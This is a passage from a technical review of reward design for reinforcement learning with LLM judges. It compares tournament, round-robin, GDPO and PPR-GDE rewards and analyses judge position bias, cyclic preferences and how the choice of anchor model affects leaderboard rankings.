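The choice of tournament setting matters more than this slip. The 55.09 is the best score from ten settings, all tested on the same benchmark, while the round-robin had one run. On average, the ten settings scored 47.1 after the first epoch and 51.8 after the second, 0.9 and 1.2 points ahead of the round-robin. The ten second-epoch scores have a standard deviation of about 3.1. If the settings were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would typically be nearly five points above the average, compared with the actual 3.3.

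Some of the scatter could reflect real differences between settings. The team suggests that heats of two suit early training, when the reports differ widely, and heats of four suit later training, when the differences are smaller. But the scores vary too erratically for this to explain them. With heats of two, the second-epoch scores for two, three and four tournaments are 52.96, 47.81 and 55.04, and it's hard to see why three tournaments would do worse than both two and four. In TourRank, more tournaments steadily improved the ranking. The results after a third epoch look more orderly, with heats of two scoring 51.91, 54.46 and 55.34 for one, four and eight tournaments.

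Each of these scores comes from a single training run, and how much runs vary depends heavily on the task. In *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), three GRPO runs with the same recipe had standard deviations of 5 to 12 points on three tests. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three GRPO runs on mathematics averaged 50.2, 50.2 and 49.5. Supervised fine-tuning runs can also vary, and in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) one of three finished about eight points below the others. Nobody has measured this variation for research reports, but the uneven scores in the table suggest that it is closer to the variation in *Never Stop Thinking* than in the mathematics runs.

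Four tournaments with heats of two take 28 judge calls, the same number as the round-robin. The two methods scored about the same after the first epoch, at 46.33 and 46.25, but the tournaments led by 4.47 points after the second. It isn't clear that the setting with the highest second-epoch score uses less compute than the round-robin. It makes 24 calls instead of 28, but each call includes four reports instead of two, so the judge reads 71% more text if the reports are equally long.

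The setting with the fewest judge calls is a single tournament with heats of four, which needs three calls and gives the eight reports only three different rewards before the format bonus. It still beat the round-robin by about 2.5 points after each of the two epochs. If more runs confirmed this, a finer reward would seem to matter less for research reports than the argument about reward resolution in ArenaRL's knockouts suggests. Comparison within the group could then also use fewer judge calls than scoring the eight reports one by one.

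### GDPO, a pointwise competitor

GDPO's second-epoch score complicates the case against pointwise scoring, because its judge scores each report separately. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) designed GDPO for training with several rewards at once, such as correctness and length. Ordinary GRPO adds up the rewards and then normalises the total. Suppose a group has two responses, scored on two pass-or-fail tests, and one response fails both. Under GRPO, the other response gets the same advantage whether it passes one test or both. GDPO normalises each reward separately within the group before adding them up, so passing both tests earns twice the advantage of passing one. It then normalises the sums across the batch to keep the size of the updates steady.

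For research reports, the separate rewards are presumably the scores on the individual rubric items. Suppose three reports get 2, 5 and 8 for coverage and 7.0, 7.2 and 6.8 for insight. GRPO adds each report's scores to get 9.0, 12.2 and 14.8, so the third report gets the highest advantage and the insight scores have little effect. GDPO first converts the coverage scores to −1.22, 0 and +1.22 and the insight scores to 0, +1.22 and −1.22. The sums are then −1.22, +1.22 and 0, so the second report ranks highest.

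This addresses a weakness of pointwise rubrics. Once nearly every report does well on an item, the item stops affecting the total, even if the remaining differences are important. But GDPO treats a lead of 0.2 on insight as equal to a lead of 3 on coverage. If the judge's insight scores vary by 0.2 from one reading to the next, the method amplifies noise, as in the illusory advantage Wang and colleagues described.

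Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool use, mathematics and code, where programs can check most of the rewards. In five runs of the tool-use experiment, its median scores for correctness and format were higher than GRPO's. Its results on open-ended text are mixed. In *Tournament-GRPO*, it trailed GRPO using the same rubric scores by 2.2 points after the first epoch and led by 9.5 after the second. *RankBuffer*, whose code comes from the same GitHub account, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with both methods, and GDPO did worse on all four tests of chat and writing. On AlpacaEval, it scored 64.35 and GRPO scored 72.73. GDPO's 50.71 may therefore owe much to one favourable run, but the same may be true of the tournament scores above it.

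### Results with other judges and policies

Qwen2.5-72B provided the training rewards and also scored the test, so a policy could have scored well by learning that model's preferences. To check this, the team had a different model, Qwen3-30B, rescore the policies from the end of the first epoch. The tournaments in this check appear to use heats of four, the default in that part of the paper.

| Reward, after epoch 1 | Marked by Qwen2.5-72B | Marked by Qwen3-30B |
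|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 32.13 | 14.12 |
| GRPO, one score per rubric item | 42.79 | 24.22 |
| GDPO | 40.61 | 33.53 |
| Round-robin | 46.25 | 35.50 |
| Heats of four, M = 1 | 48.79 | 38.64 |
| Heats of four, M = 2 | 49.99 | 42.02 |
| Heats of four, M = 3 | 42.60 | 38.71 |
| Heats of four, M = 4 | 49.90 | 43.06 |

This is the paper's best evidence for tournaments over the round-robin. All four tournament runs beat the round-robin run, by 3.1 to 7.6 points, including the one that had trailed it under the training judge. There was only one round-robin run, so the result could be due to chance if that run was unlucky. GRPO with rubric scores fell from first among the pointwise methods to last, probably because the policy had overfit to its training judge.

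Every score was also lower with the new judge. None of the policies came near 50, so the judge rated every policy's reports clearly worse than the reference. The team didn't use this judge to score the second-epoch policies, including the one that scored 55.09. When the team scored the first-epoch policies three times with Qwen3-30B, the standard deviations were at most 0.1. That rules out random variation in scoring as the cause of the large differences, but not chance variation in training.

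Two further experiments changed the training itself, again with heats of four. With a 3-billion-parameter policy, the four tournament settings scored between 45.88 and 48.94 after the second epoch, compared with 41.67 for the better of two pointwise GRPO runs. With Qwen3-30B as the training judge, they scored between 49.28 and 55.75, compared with 47.65 for pointwise GRPO. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 23.59 in the second experiment but 14.12 in the re-marking. Both reportedly used the same judge, so something else about the marking must have differed. Tournaments beat plain pointwise GRPO in all of these comparisons, but neither experiment included a round-robin or GDPO.

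The team also tested first-epoch policies on HealthBench-Professional, a set of medical tasks. The tournaments with heats of two scored between 51.05 and 52.54, averaging 51.6, and the round-robin scored 51.69. The pointwise methods scored between 48.21 and 50.55, with GDPO the lowest. On these tasks, comparing reports with one another worked slightly better than scoring them separately, and tournaments and the round-robin performed almost the same.

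## Position bias and the judging of each pair in both orders

When a judge compares two texts, their order often affects which one it prefers. This position bias is present in every recipe described so far. It is nearly harmless when responses are compared against a fixed anchor, but when they are compared within a group, it can give a response an advantage unrelated to its quality.

### How often the order decides the verdict

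*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that most of the judges it tested favoured the first text. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 judges in more than 150,000 evaluations. On MT-Bench, a set of general questions, the judges picked the same answer in both orders between 57% and 82% of the time. When the most capable judges read the same prompt several times, they gave their most common answer more than 95% of the time, so chance explains few of the changes in choice when the order was swapped.

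The direction of the bias depends on the task as well as the judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost neutral on MT-Bench but favoured the second answer on DevBench, a set of software development tasks. When Jia and colleagues used the model to compare pieces of Chinese writing, it gave the first text the higher score about 60% of the time.

Newer judges still show position bias. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping two summaries reversed the verdict for 24% of pairs with GPT-OSS-120b and 53% with DeepSeek-V3.1. *BayesJudge* (2026) identified 908 pairs of summaries on which Claude Haiku 4.5 showed this bias. The model chose the second summary in both orders for 794 of them and the first in both orders for only one.

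*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures how far a position's share of wins is from one half. Across 21 judges, the figure ranges from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. If there are no ties, 0.192 means that the judge reverses at least 38% of its verdicts when the texts swap places. A figure near zero doesn't rule out such reversals, because a judge that favours the first text in some pairs and the second in others can also score zero.

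In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six judges compare texts from two sets that people had already rated, one of reading passages for schools and the other of student essays. In the table, "close" pairs are the quarter of pairs with the smallest difference in human ratings, and "far" pairs are the quarter with the largest.

| Judge | Texts | Same verdict in both orders, close pairs | Same verdict, far pairs | Reversals that favour the first text |
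|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Passages | 66% | 96% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Essays | 62% | 84% | 3% |
| Ministral-3-14B | Passages | 73% | 97% | 89% |
| Ministral-3-14B | Essays | 77% | 94% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Passages | 57% | 96% | 99% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Essays | 78% | 95% | 86% |

Brocai and Becker argue that reversals on close pairs do little harm to a ranking. Under the Bradley-Terry model, either outcome is plausible when two texts are nearly equal, so a wrong verdict adds little false evidence. Across their 12 combinations of judge and text type, the accuracy of the final ranking correlated at 0.90 with consistency on far pairs, but only at 0.25 with consistency on close pairs.

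This is less reassuring for reinforcement learning, because a group of responses from one policy may consist almost entirely of close pairs, whereas a collection of school essays contains both good and bad work. GRPO then magnifies the differences in reward, whether they come from quality or position.

### A constant bias in the two designs

Suppose that being shown first adds a constant $b$ to a text's log-odds of winning, which are the logarithm of its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. With $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the Bradley-Terry model becomes

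$$P(x \text{ beats } y \mid x \text{ first}) = \sigma(q(x) - q(y) + b).$$

If a fixed anchor $a$ is always first, response $i$ has the reward

$$r_i = \sigma(q_i - q_a - b) = \sigma(q_i - (q_a + b)).$$

An unbiased judge would give exactly this result if the anchor were better by $b$. If the judge favours the second text, $b$ is negative and the anchor is effectively weaker. Either way, the bias shifts every response alike and leaves their order unchanged. For responses with qualities 0, 1, 2 and 3, an anchor of 1.5 and a bias of 0.5, the advantages are −1.23, −0.59, 0.41 and 1.41. Without the bias, they are −1.32, −0.51, 0.51 and 1.32.

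In a round-robin, the effect depends on how often each response comes first. Suppose all $G$ responses are equally good, and response $i$ is first in $f_i$ of its $G-1$ comparisons. Its expected reward is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{2} + \left(\frac{2f_i}{G-1} - 1\right)\left(\sigma(b) - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

A response that always comes first gets $\sigma(b)$, and one that always comes second gets $1-\sigma(b)$. Such a fixed order can easily arise by accident. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the released code for Pref-GRPO judges each pair once, with the lower-numbered image first. The first image in the group therefore comes first in every comparison, and the last image always comes second.

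Chang and colleagues found that their judge favoured the image shown first when it judged each pair in only one order. If such a judge picked the first of two equally good images 60% of the time, the first image in the group would have an expected win rate of 0.6 and the last 0.4.

A response's number normally has nothing to do with its content, so the advantage of being shown first averages out over many groups instead of pushing the policy in a particular direction. It does add noise. For eight equally good responses, a 60% preference for the first position accounts for about a ninth of the variance in their win rates, and random verdicts account for the rest. The bias would do more harm if the order depended on the content, for example if the software numbered responses as they finished, so that short ones came first.

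When Chang and colleagues trained image generators with the same judge, a reward based on both orders produced a better generator than a reward based on one order. Judging each pair twice also averages out some of the judge's random errors, so removing position bias may not explain the whole difference.

### When the bias is largest between close texts

Shi and colleagues also found that judges were less consistent when two answers were closer in quality. A constant bias $b$ would produce the same pattern if the judge always picks the text with the higher log-odds, because its verdict then reverses with the order whenever the difference in quality is smaller than $b$. The finding therefore doesn't prove that the bias is stronger for close pairs.

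If the bias shrinks as the gap in quality grows, a fixed anchor can rank responses in the wrong order. Suppose the first text gets a bonus of 2 only when the two texts are within 0.5 of each other in quality. With the anchor first, a response that is 0.4 worse than the anchor wins 8% of the time, while one that is 1 worse wins 27%. This reversal happens only in the extreme case where the bias falls faster than the gap grows. A bias that falls more slowly just compresses or stretches the rewards near the anchor.

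Position bias becomes a bigger problem for within-group comparison as the policy's responses become more alike, because more of the comparisons are close. A fixed reference response that is much better or worse than the policy's responses avoids close comparisons, but the resulting rewards are likely to saturate.

### PPR-GDE and the removal of ties

In *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) deal with position bias by discarding every pair whose verdict depends on the order. Their method, PPR-GDE, trains models to answer questions in the voice of a given character. For each prompt, the policy writes eight responses, and the algorithm divides them at random into four pairs. The judge reads each pair in both orders and must choose a winner each time. A response wins only if the judge picks it both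 times; otherwise the pair counts as a tie and the update uses neither response.

Winners get a positive reward and losers a negative one. To discourage padding, the algorithm multiplies each winner's reward by the length of the shortest winning response divided by the winner's own length. Suppose one pair ties, the three winners have lengths of 100, 150 and 200 tokens, and the basic reward is 1. The winners get 1, 0.67 and 0.5, and the losers get −1. GRPO's normalisation turns these into advantages of +1.30, +0.92, +0.73 and −0.99, so even the longest winner has a much higher advantage than the losers.

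The scheme needs only eight judge calls, the same as scoring each response once, but the draw introduces some errors. With a perfect judge, the four wins and four losses separate 16 of the 28 pairs of responses, but on average two of those 16 are in the wrong order. For instance, the second-best response loses if it is drawn against the best.

Discarding ties can also waste a lot of the policy's output. In OpenRS, the judge's verdict reversed for about 45% of pairs later in training. At that rate, PPR-GDE would use an average of 4.4 of the eight responses. It would lose all four pairs in 4% of groups and keep only one pair in another 20%. Because the training objective averages over the remaining responses, each response in a group with one decided pair counts four times as much as a response in a group with four. This puts a lot of weight on a single pair, although the judge did reach the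 same verdict on it in both orders.

The last part of the reward encourages variety. An embedding model converts each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the algorithm measures how far each response is from its subgroup's average. It rescales these distances to a range of 0 to 1, multiplies them by a chosen weight and adds them to the pairwise rewards. If the responses in a subgroup are all about equally far from the average, they get no diversity reward.

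### Role-playing results and ablations

Cao and colleagues trained three small Qwen models for 400 steps on 11,895 examples. A judge scored the responses from 0 to 5 for the character's style, general quality and knowledge specific to the character. The table gives the average score and the number of clusters of responses with similar meanings. More clusters mean more variety.

| Policy | Before RL | PPO | GRPO | PPR-GDE | Clusters, GRPO | Clusters, PPR-GDE |
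|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.78 | 4.06 | 4.06 | 4.17 | 1.98 | 2.27 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.23 | 3.85 | 3.97 | 4.21 | 2.39 | 3.02 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2.84 | 4.08 | 4.15 | 4.05 | 1.39 | 2.04 |

PPR-GDE had the best average for the two larger models but not for the smallest, which scored 2.25 for general quality with PPR-GDE and 2.99 with GRPO. In a separate test of longer conversations, PPR-GDE led for all three models, though its lead over GRPO for the 3-billion-parameter model was only 0.02 on a scale from 1 to 5. It also produced more clusters than GRPO for every model, but fewer than the untrained models.

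The ablations on the 3-billion-parameter model help separate the effect of the pairwise reward from that of the diversity reward. The first row below is the ordinary GRPO run from the main experiment.

| Reward | Style | General quality | Character knowledge | Average | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 4.88 | 2.51 | 4.79 | 4.06 | 1.98 |
| Pointwise and diversity | 4.22 | 2.72 | 4.32 | 3.76 | 7.67 |
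| Pairwise | 4.97 | 2.81 | 4.90 | 4.23 | 1.84 |
| Pairwise and diversity | 4.99 | 2.60 | 4.93 | 4.17 | 2.27 |

The pairwise reward without the diversity term had the highest average, 0.17 above pointwise GRPO. Most of this lead came from general quality, since the style marks were already close to the maximum of 5. This version produced slightly fewer clusters than GRPO, so the extra variety in the full method comes from the diversity term, which also lowers general quality somewhat. Raising its weight from 0 to 1 steadily increased the number of clusters and hardly changed the style marks.

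Cao and colleagues conclude from the second row that the pairwise reward keeps the diversity term under control. A likely reason is that the pairwise reward always leaves a gap between winners and losers, while the pointwise judge gives only whole-number scores from 0 to 5. When most responses in a group get the same pointwise score, the diversity term supplies nearly all the difference between their rewards, and GRPO magnifies that difference.

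The length adjustment seems to have had a limited effect. In the paper's examples, PPR-GDE's answers are many times longer than GRPO's. When asked what brings warmth and comfort, the GRPO model answers in the voice of the poet Li Bai with one line about home and friends, while the PPR-GDE model writes a long speech about wine and moonlight, with stage directions. Longer answers may have room for more variety, which would raise the cluster counts.

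None of these runs judged the pairs in only one order or kept the ties, so they support the complete pairwise reward but don't measure how much judging each pair in the second order contributes. The image experiment by Chang and colleagues is better evidence of that contribution.

### Remedies and their costs

The costs below are for a group of eight.

| Comparisons | How the recipe handles order | Judge calls |
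|---|---|---|
| Fixed anchor (Lei and colleagues) | Policy's text always second | 8 |
| Random separate pairs (Cao and colleagues) | Both orders, reversals discarded | 8 |
| Seeded knockout (Zhang and colleagues) | Both orders, scores added | 28 |
| Round-robin (Pref-GRPO's released code) | One order, lower number first | 28 |
| Round-robin (Chang and colleagues) | Both orders, log-odds added | 56 |

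Lei and colleagues deliberately put the policy's text second. They expected the judge to favour the first text, so the policy would have to write something better to win. Using a single order also halves the number of judgements. The handicap can delay saturation as well. If a response would beat the anchor 95% of the time, a bias of 0.5 against it lowers the figure to 92%, and the share of groups of eight with identical rewards falls from 66% to 51%. But the judge may favour the second text for this kind of writing, in which case this order would make the anchor easier to beat and saturation would come sooner.

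Random order is a poor choice with a fixed anchor because it makes the anchor effectively stronger by $b$ for half of the responses and weaker by $b$ for the other half. With a bias of 0.5, two responses that are each as good as the anchor could have a 38% and a 62% chance of beating it. Keeping the anchor in the same position avoids this noise without requiring extra judgments.

Randomising the order helps in a round-robin, where no single order treats all responses alike, because it prevents one response from coming first every time. But it doesn't correct any individual verdict. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) makes this distinction for an evaluator that gives each pair a score $s(x,y)$, which is positive if it prefers $x$, the first text. Half of $s(x,y) - s(y,x)$ is the part that depends on the content, and half of $s(x,y) + s(y,x)$ is the part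 that depends on the order. The order part was on average 1.5 times as large as the content part, even though the evaluator had been trained on pairs in random order.

Planning which response comes first in each comparison is better than choosing at random, and it takes no more judge calls. In a group of eight, each response can come first in three or four of its seven comparisons. If the judge has a 60% preference for the first position, this bias then shifts a response's win rate by at most about 0.014. With random order, the shift can reach 0.1, which happens when a response comes first in all seven comparisons or in none.

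Zhang and colleagues add each text's scores from the two orders, which removes a constant position bias from the comparison. Suppose a judge would give two texts 7.0 and 7.2 but adds 0.5 to whichever comes first. Whichever text comes first then wins, by 7.5 to 7.2 in one order and 7.7 to 7.0 in the other, so PPR-GDE would discard the pair. Adding the scores gives 14.5 and 14.9, so the better text wins. If the bonus differs between the two readings, the sum doesn't remove it completely.

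Chang and colleagues found a similar benefit from keeping the strength of each preference. They used a judge to help pick the best of eight images and measured how much of the possible improvement in an independent quality score each method achieved. Judging in one order achieved 47.7%, counting the verdicts from both orders achieved 56.1%, and adding the log-odds from both orders achieved 64.2%. The last method also used an extra rule to handle cycles, which may explain part of its lead.

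*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) has the policy judge each pair of its own responses several times, half of them in each order. If the verdict reverses with the order, each response gets half a win instead of both being removed. SERL also ignores comparisons between responses of very different lengths and gives more credit to shorter winners. Training raised Qwen3-8B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 52.37% to 59.90%, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of swapping the order. Judging every pair in a group of eight responses just once in each order would take 56 calls. *Think Before You Score* (2026) cites the number of calls pairwise judging needs as a reason to train an image reward model on pairs but score each image separately during reinforcement learning.

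Developers can also train the judge to be less biased, which adds no judge calls while the policy trains. Jia and colleagues trained their own judge on Claude's judgments. Of 1,000 pairs, they kept the 500 that Claude had judged correctly in both orders, and included each in both orders. The new judge initially favoured the second text, but during reinforcement learning the rate at which it chose each position moved towards 50%. A further adjustment reduced the variation between batches. If the judge picked the first text in 60% of a batch, the adjustment multiplied the advantage by 0.8 for correctly choosing a first text and by 1.2 for correctly choosing a second.

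A judge that favors each position equally often over a batch can still have opposite biases on different pairs, so its consistency also needs checking pair by pair. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) rewarded an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge for agreeing with itself across orders, which raised its consistency on MT-Bench from 80.6% to 83.1%. *ConsistRM* (2026), which trains a judge on its own consistent verdicts, reports a gain of 5.3 points on a measure that requires both orders to agree, compared with 1.4 for ordinary fine-tuning. Gains of this size make it less important to judge each pair in both orders, but doing so is still necessary when most of the pairs are close in quality.

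## Fixed opponents and cyclic preferences in model leaderboards

A judge's preferences can be intransitive, meaning they form cycles, even when it reads every pair in both orders. These cycles affect fixed anchors and within-group comparison differently. Most of the evidence about them comes from leaderboards, which use a fixed anchor on a large scale.

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard rank language models by having a judge compare each model's answers with a single baseline model's. A model's score is its average win rate over several hundred prompts. If the baseline is one of 20 models, this takes 19 comparisons per prompt, whereas a round-robin takes 190. This method assumes that if A does better against the baseline than B does, A would also beat B. Researchers can test this assumption by running the full round-robin once and comparing the two rankings.

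### One cycle under three rewards

Suppose a group contains three texts, and the judge always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Such a judge needn't be careless. It might consider three criteria and pick whichever text is ahead on two of them:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot | A | B | C |
| Style | B | C | A |
| Accuracy | C | A | B |

A leads B on plot and accuracy, B leads C on plot and style, and C leads A on style and accuracy.

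In a round-robin, each text wins one of its two comparisons. All three rewards are 0.5, so the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

The order depends on which text is drawn as the pivot. If A is the pivot, C beats it and B loses to it, so the order is C, A, B. Drawing B gives A, B, C, and drawing C gives B, C, A. Each text comes first for one of the three pivots, so the effects cancel over many draws, but any single update arbitrarily favours one text.

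If A, B and C beat a fixed anchor with probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, their advantages are +1.07, +0.27 and −1.34. These numbers rank the texts without a cycle, and the same anchor gives the same order every time. But the update discourages C, even though the judge would prefer it to A in a direct comparison. Any ranking of the three texts contradicts at least one of the judge's verdicts, and a different anchor might have put C first.

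The best result depends on what caused the cycle. If the texts have different strengths, as in the table, a three-way tie is a fair summary, and the anchor's order partly reflects the choice of anchor. If instead A is the best text, C is the worst, and the judge wrongly preferred C to A, the anchor's order is correct. The pivot's order is then correct only if B is drawn as the pivot, and the round-robin still ties all three texts, so the group provides no training signal.

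A cycle does less damage in a larger group. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a classical formula that counts the cyclic triples in a round-robin without ties. If response $i$ wins $s_i$ comparisons, the number is

$$T = \binom{G}{3} - \sum_{i=1}^{G} \binom{s_i}{2}.$$

In every triple without a cycle, one response beats the other two, so the sum counts exactly those triples. Suppose the top three of eight responses form a cycle, and all other verdicts follow the true order. The responses then have 6, 6, 6, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, and the formula gives 56 − 55 = 1 cycle. The top three each get an advantage of +1.12, whereas without the cycle they would get +1.53, +1.09 and +0.65. The other five advantages barely change.

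A developer who already runs a round-robin can therefore monitor cycles without extra judge calls. A low cycle count doesn't guarantee a reliable ranking, though. When Pokharel and colleagues had three models rank people for housing support and emergency care, Llama produced the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings were the most consistent across runs.

### How often judges produce cycles

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) studied 20 models on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. They ran the judge on each pair of answers twice in each order, then averaged the four probabilities it gave for preferring the first model's answer.

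Their "hard" measure treats an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie and counts the instructions on which the three verdicts fit no ranking. These include cases where A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. This can be reasonable, since two differences each too small to notice may add up to a noticeable one. *TrustJudge* (2025) defines these violations separately from circular ones. Xu and colleagues also report results without the tie range, where essentially all the remaining violations are true cycles.

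| Gaps between the three models | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, cycles only | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both wide | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| First wide, second narrow | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| First narrow, second wide | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| Both narrow | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, cycles were most common among models of similar strength. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced far more violations involving ties because its preference usually depended on the order of the two responses, so averaging over both orders gave scores near 0.5.

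The "soft" measure also detects inconsistent strengths of preference. If A beats B with probability 0.9 and B beats C with probability 0.9, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that A beats C with probability 0.99. A judge that puts this probability at 0.6 produces no cycle, but its preference for A over C is much weaker than predicted. Xu and colleagues predict each of the three probabilities from the other two and average the distances between prediction and observation. This measure was also highest for GPT-4-Turbo when the three models were close. It can overstate the problem because a judge that ranks texts perfectly still scores badly if its probabilities don't follow the Bradley-Terry curve.

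Most of the cycles involved verdicts that depended on the order in which the judge saw the responses. When GPT-4-Turbo judged the three closely matched models, its preferences for all three pairs held in both orders on 217 instructions. Only one of these had a cycle, compared with 22 of the other 588. Averaging both orders instead of choosing one at random reduced GPT-4-Turbo's hard violations by 17% to 44%. Xu and colleagues argue that the judge's shifting criteria are a second cause of cycles, but a single case out of 217 is weak evidence for that.

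Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason before answering made its verdicts more consistent across response orders but raised the number of cycles from 23 to 47. Giving it a checklist of criteria without asking for reasoning left the number at 23. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also reports that reasoning made pairwise judges less transitive, though more accurate.

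More recent judges produce cycles at similar rates. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had judges compare every pair in sets of four responses. They found at least one cycle in 5.0% of sets with GPT-5.2 and 8.2% with DeepSeek-V3.2. A set of four contains four triples, so roughly 1% to 4% of triples were cyclic. On the school texts and student essays that Brocai and Becker used, strict cycles made up 0.0% of triples for all six judges. Nearly all the violations of transitivity involved ties, and violations were most common for judges whose verdicts often changed with the order of the texts.

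Liu and colleagues attribute most cycles to random error, although they accept that some preferences are truly cyclic. A simple calculation supports this view. If verdicts are independent and follow the Bradley-Terry model, three equally good texts form a cycle 25% of the time, and texts with qualities of 0, 1 and 2 do so 13% of the time. The observed rates are lower than both, so they could occur even if the judge had no cyclic preferences.

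A cautious judge produces fewer cycles but is less accurate. When Liu and colleagues told a judge to declare a tie whenever it was in doubt, the share of sets with cycles fell from 6.7% under their main prompt to 2.3%, and accuracy fell from 85.7% to 76.8%. The damage from cycles seems limited. Removing them from win-rate rewards raised a trained policy's Arena-Hard score from 51.6 to 52.9, with standard deviations of about 1 over five runs.

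### How much the baseline changes a ranking

Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, which gave 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models had the same position in all 20. On average, 61% of the models had the same position in any two rankings. They conclude that rankings against a fixed baseline are unreliable, but comparing exact positions is a demanding test, because two neighbours that trade places both count as having moved. In *LaoBench* (2025), a benchmark for the Lao language, changing the baseline changed the win rates but left the order largely stable.

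Cycles on single instructions mostly averaged out over the full set of 805. Xu and colleagues found no cycles in the models' average win rates, but one appeared when they used a single reading of each pair in a random order.

They then fitted the Bradley-Terry model to the full round-robin and compared the result with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes. They measured agreement with Kendall's correlation, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Converting the correlations into pairs gives a clearer picture:

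| Ranking of 20 models | Kendall correlation | Pairs out of order, of 190 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 63.2% | 35 |
| Round-robin | 68.4% | 30 |
| Fixed baseline, corrected for length | 82.1% | 17 |
| Round-robin, corrected for length | 86.3% | 13 |

Replacing the fixed baseline with a round-robin put four or five more pairs in the right order, while correcting for the judge's preference for long answers did so for 17 or 18. That preference, which favours the same answers against any opponent, caused many more ranking errors here than the fixed baseline did.

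A method with fewer comparisons keeps much of the round-robin's small advantage. Xu and colleagues also tested placing each new model by comparing it with opponents close to its current estimated strength. The twentieth model is then compared with only five opponents instead of 19, and the final rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena almost as well as the round-robin's did.

### Why a middling opponent works best

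Baselines also differ in how much information they provide. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) compared 22 models on Arena-Hard's 750 prompts. Five judges each compared every pair of models on every prompt, making 866,250 comparisons in total. The team could then rank the models using each one in turn as the anchor, and compare each ranking with the one from the full round-robin.

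With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a model of middling strength. Its ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.957 with the full ranking, so about 5 of the 231 model pairs were out of order. The worst anchor was o3, the strongest model, with a correlation of 0.818 and 21 pairs out of order. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest models, did almost as badly at 0.827. The correlation follows an upside-down U as the anchor's strength increases.

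The pattern appeared with all five judges and also on AlpacaEval, where weak anchors did worse. With Falcon 40B as the anchor, the correlation was 0.600, compared with 0.964 for the two best anchors.

The cause is the saturation that affects anchors in training. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so wins and losses alone could not rank the other models on those prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a comparison informative if two models get different verdicts against the anchor. The share of informative comparisons ranged from 45% with o3 as the anchor to 61% with o3 Mini. If a perfectly consistent judge recorded only wins and losses, an anchor ranked exactly in the middle would separate about half of all pairs. The judges in this study could separate more than half because they also declared ties and distinguished clear wins from slight ones. Without those finer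 verdicts, o3's share would have been much lower.

Anchors with a higher share of informative comparisons tended to give better rankings, but that share explained only about 59% of the variation between anchors. Random verdicts also produce differences, as they do with win rates, so a judge that tossed a coin would make half of the comparisons informative.

The full round-robin isn't a perfect standard either. The next table shows how well three rankings by each judge agreed with Chatbot Arena's human ranking.

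| Judge | Full round-robin | Average of 22 single anchors | o3 as the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.514 | 0.510 | 0.305 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.495 | 0.480 | 0.324 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.429 | 0.415 | 0.295 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.419 | 0.413 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.333 | 0.343 | 0.257 |

An average anchor matched human opinion about as well as the round-robin did, with less than a tenth of the comparisons. The strongest model was a poor anchor for every judge. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the choice of anchor matters about as much as the choice of judge. But they compare the best and worst of 22 anchors with the best and worst of five judges, which exaggerates the effect of the anchor. The standard deviations are a fairer comparison and are also similar, at 0.04 to 0.07 across anchors and about 0.06 across judges.

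An anchor that provides little information also requires more prompts. Suppose one model does better than another on 55% of the informative prompts, meaning those that separate the two. Detecting this difference with 80% probability, using a one-sided test at the 5% level, takes 617 informative prompts. The total is 1,012 prompts if 61% are informative and 1,372 if 45% are, but Arena-Hard has only 750. At average informativeness, the test needs 1,143 prompts, or 930 if it also uses the size of each win. If the better model is ahead on 60% of informative prompts, 251 to 341 prompts in total are enough.

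These figures also apply to tests of trained policies. Even with a well-chosen opponent, the 250 requests in Open-Travel are barely enough to detect a 60–40 difference between two policies.

### From leaderboards to training groups

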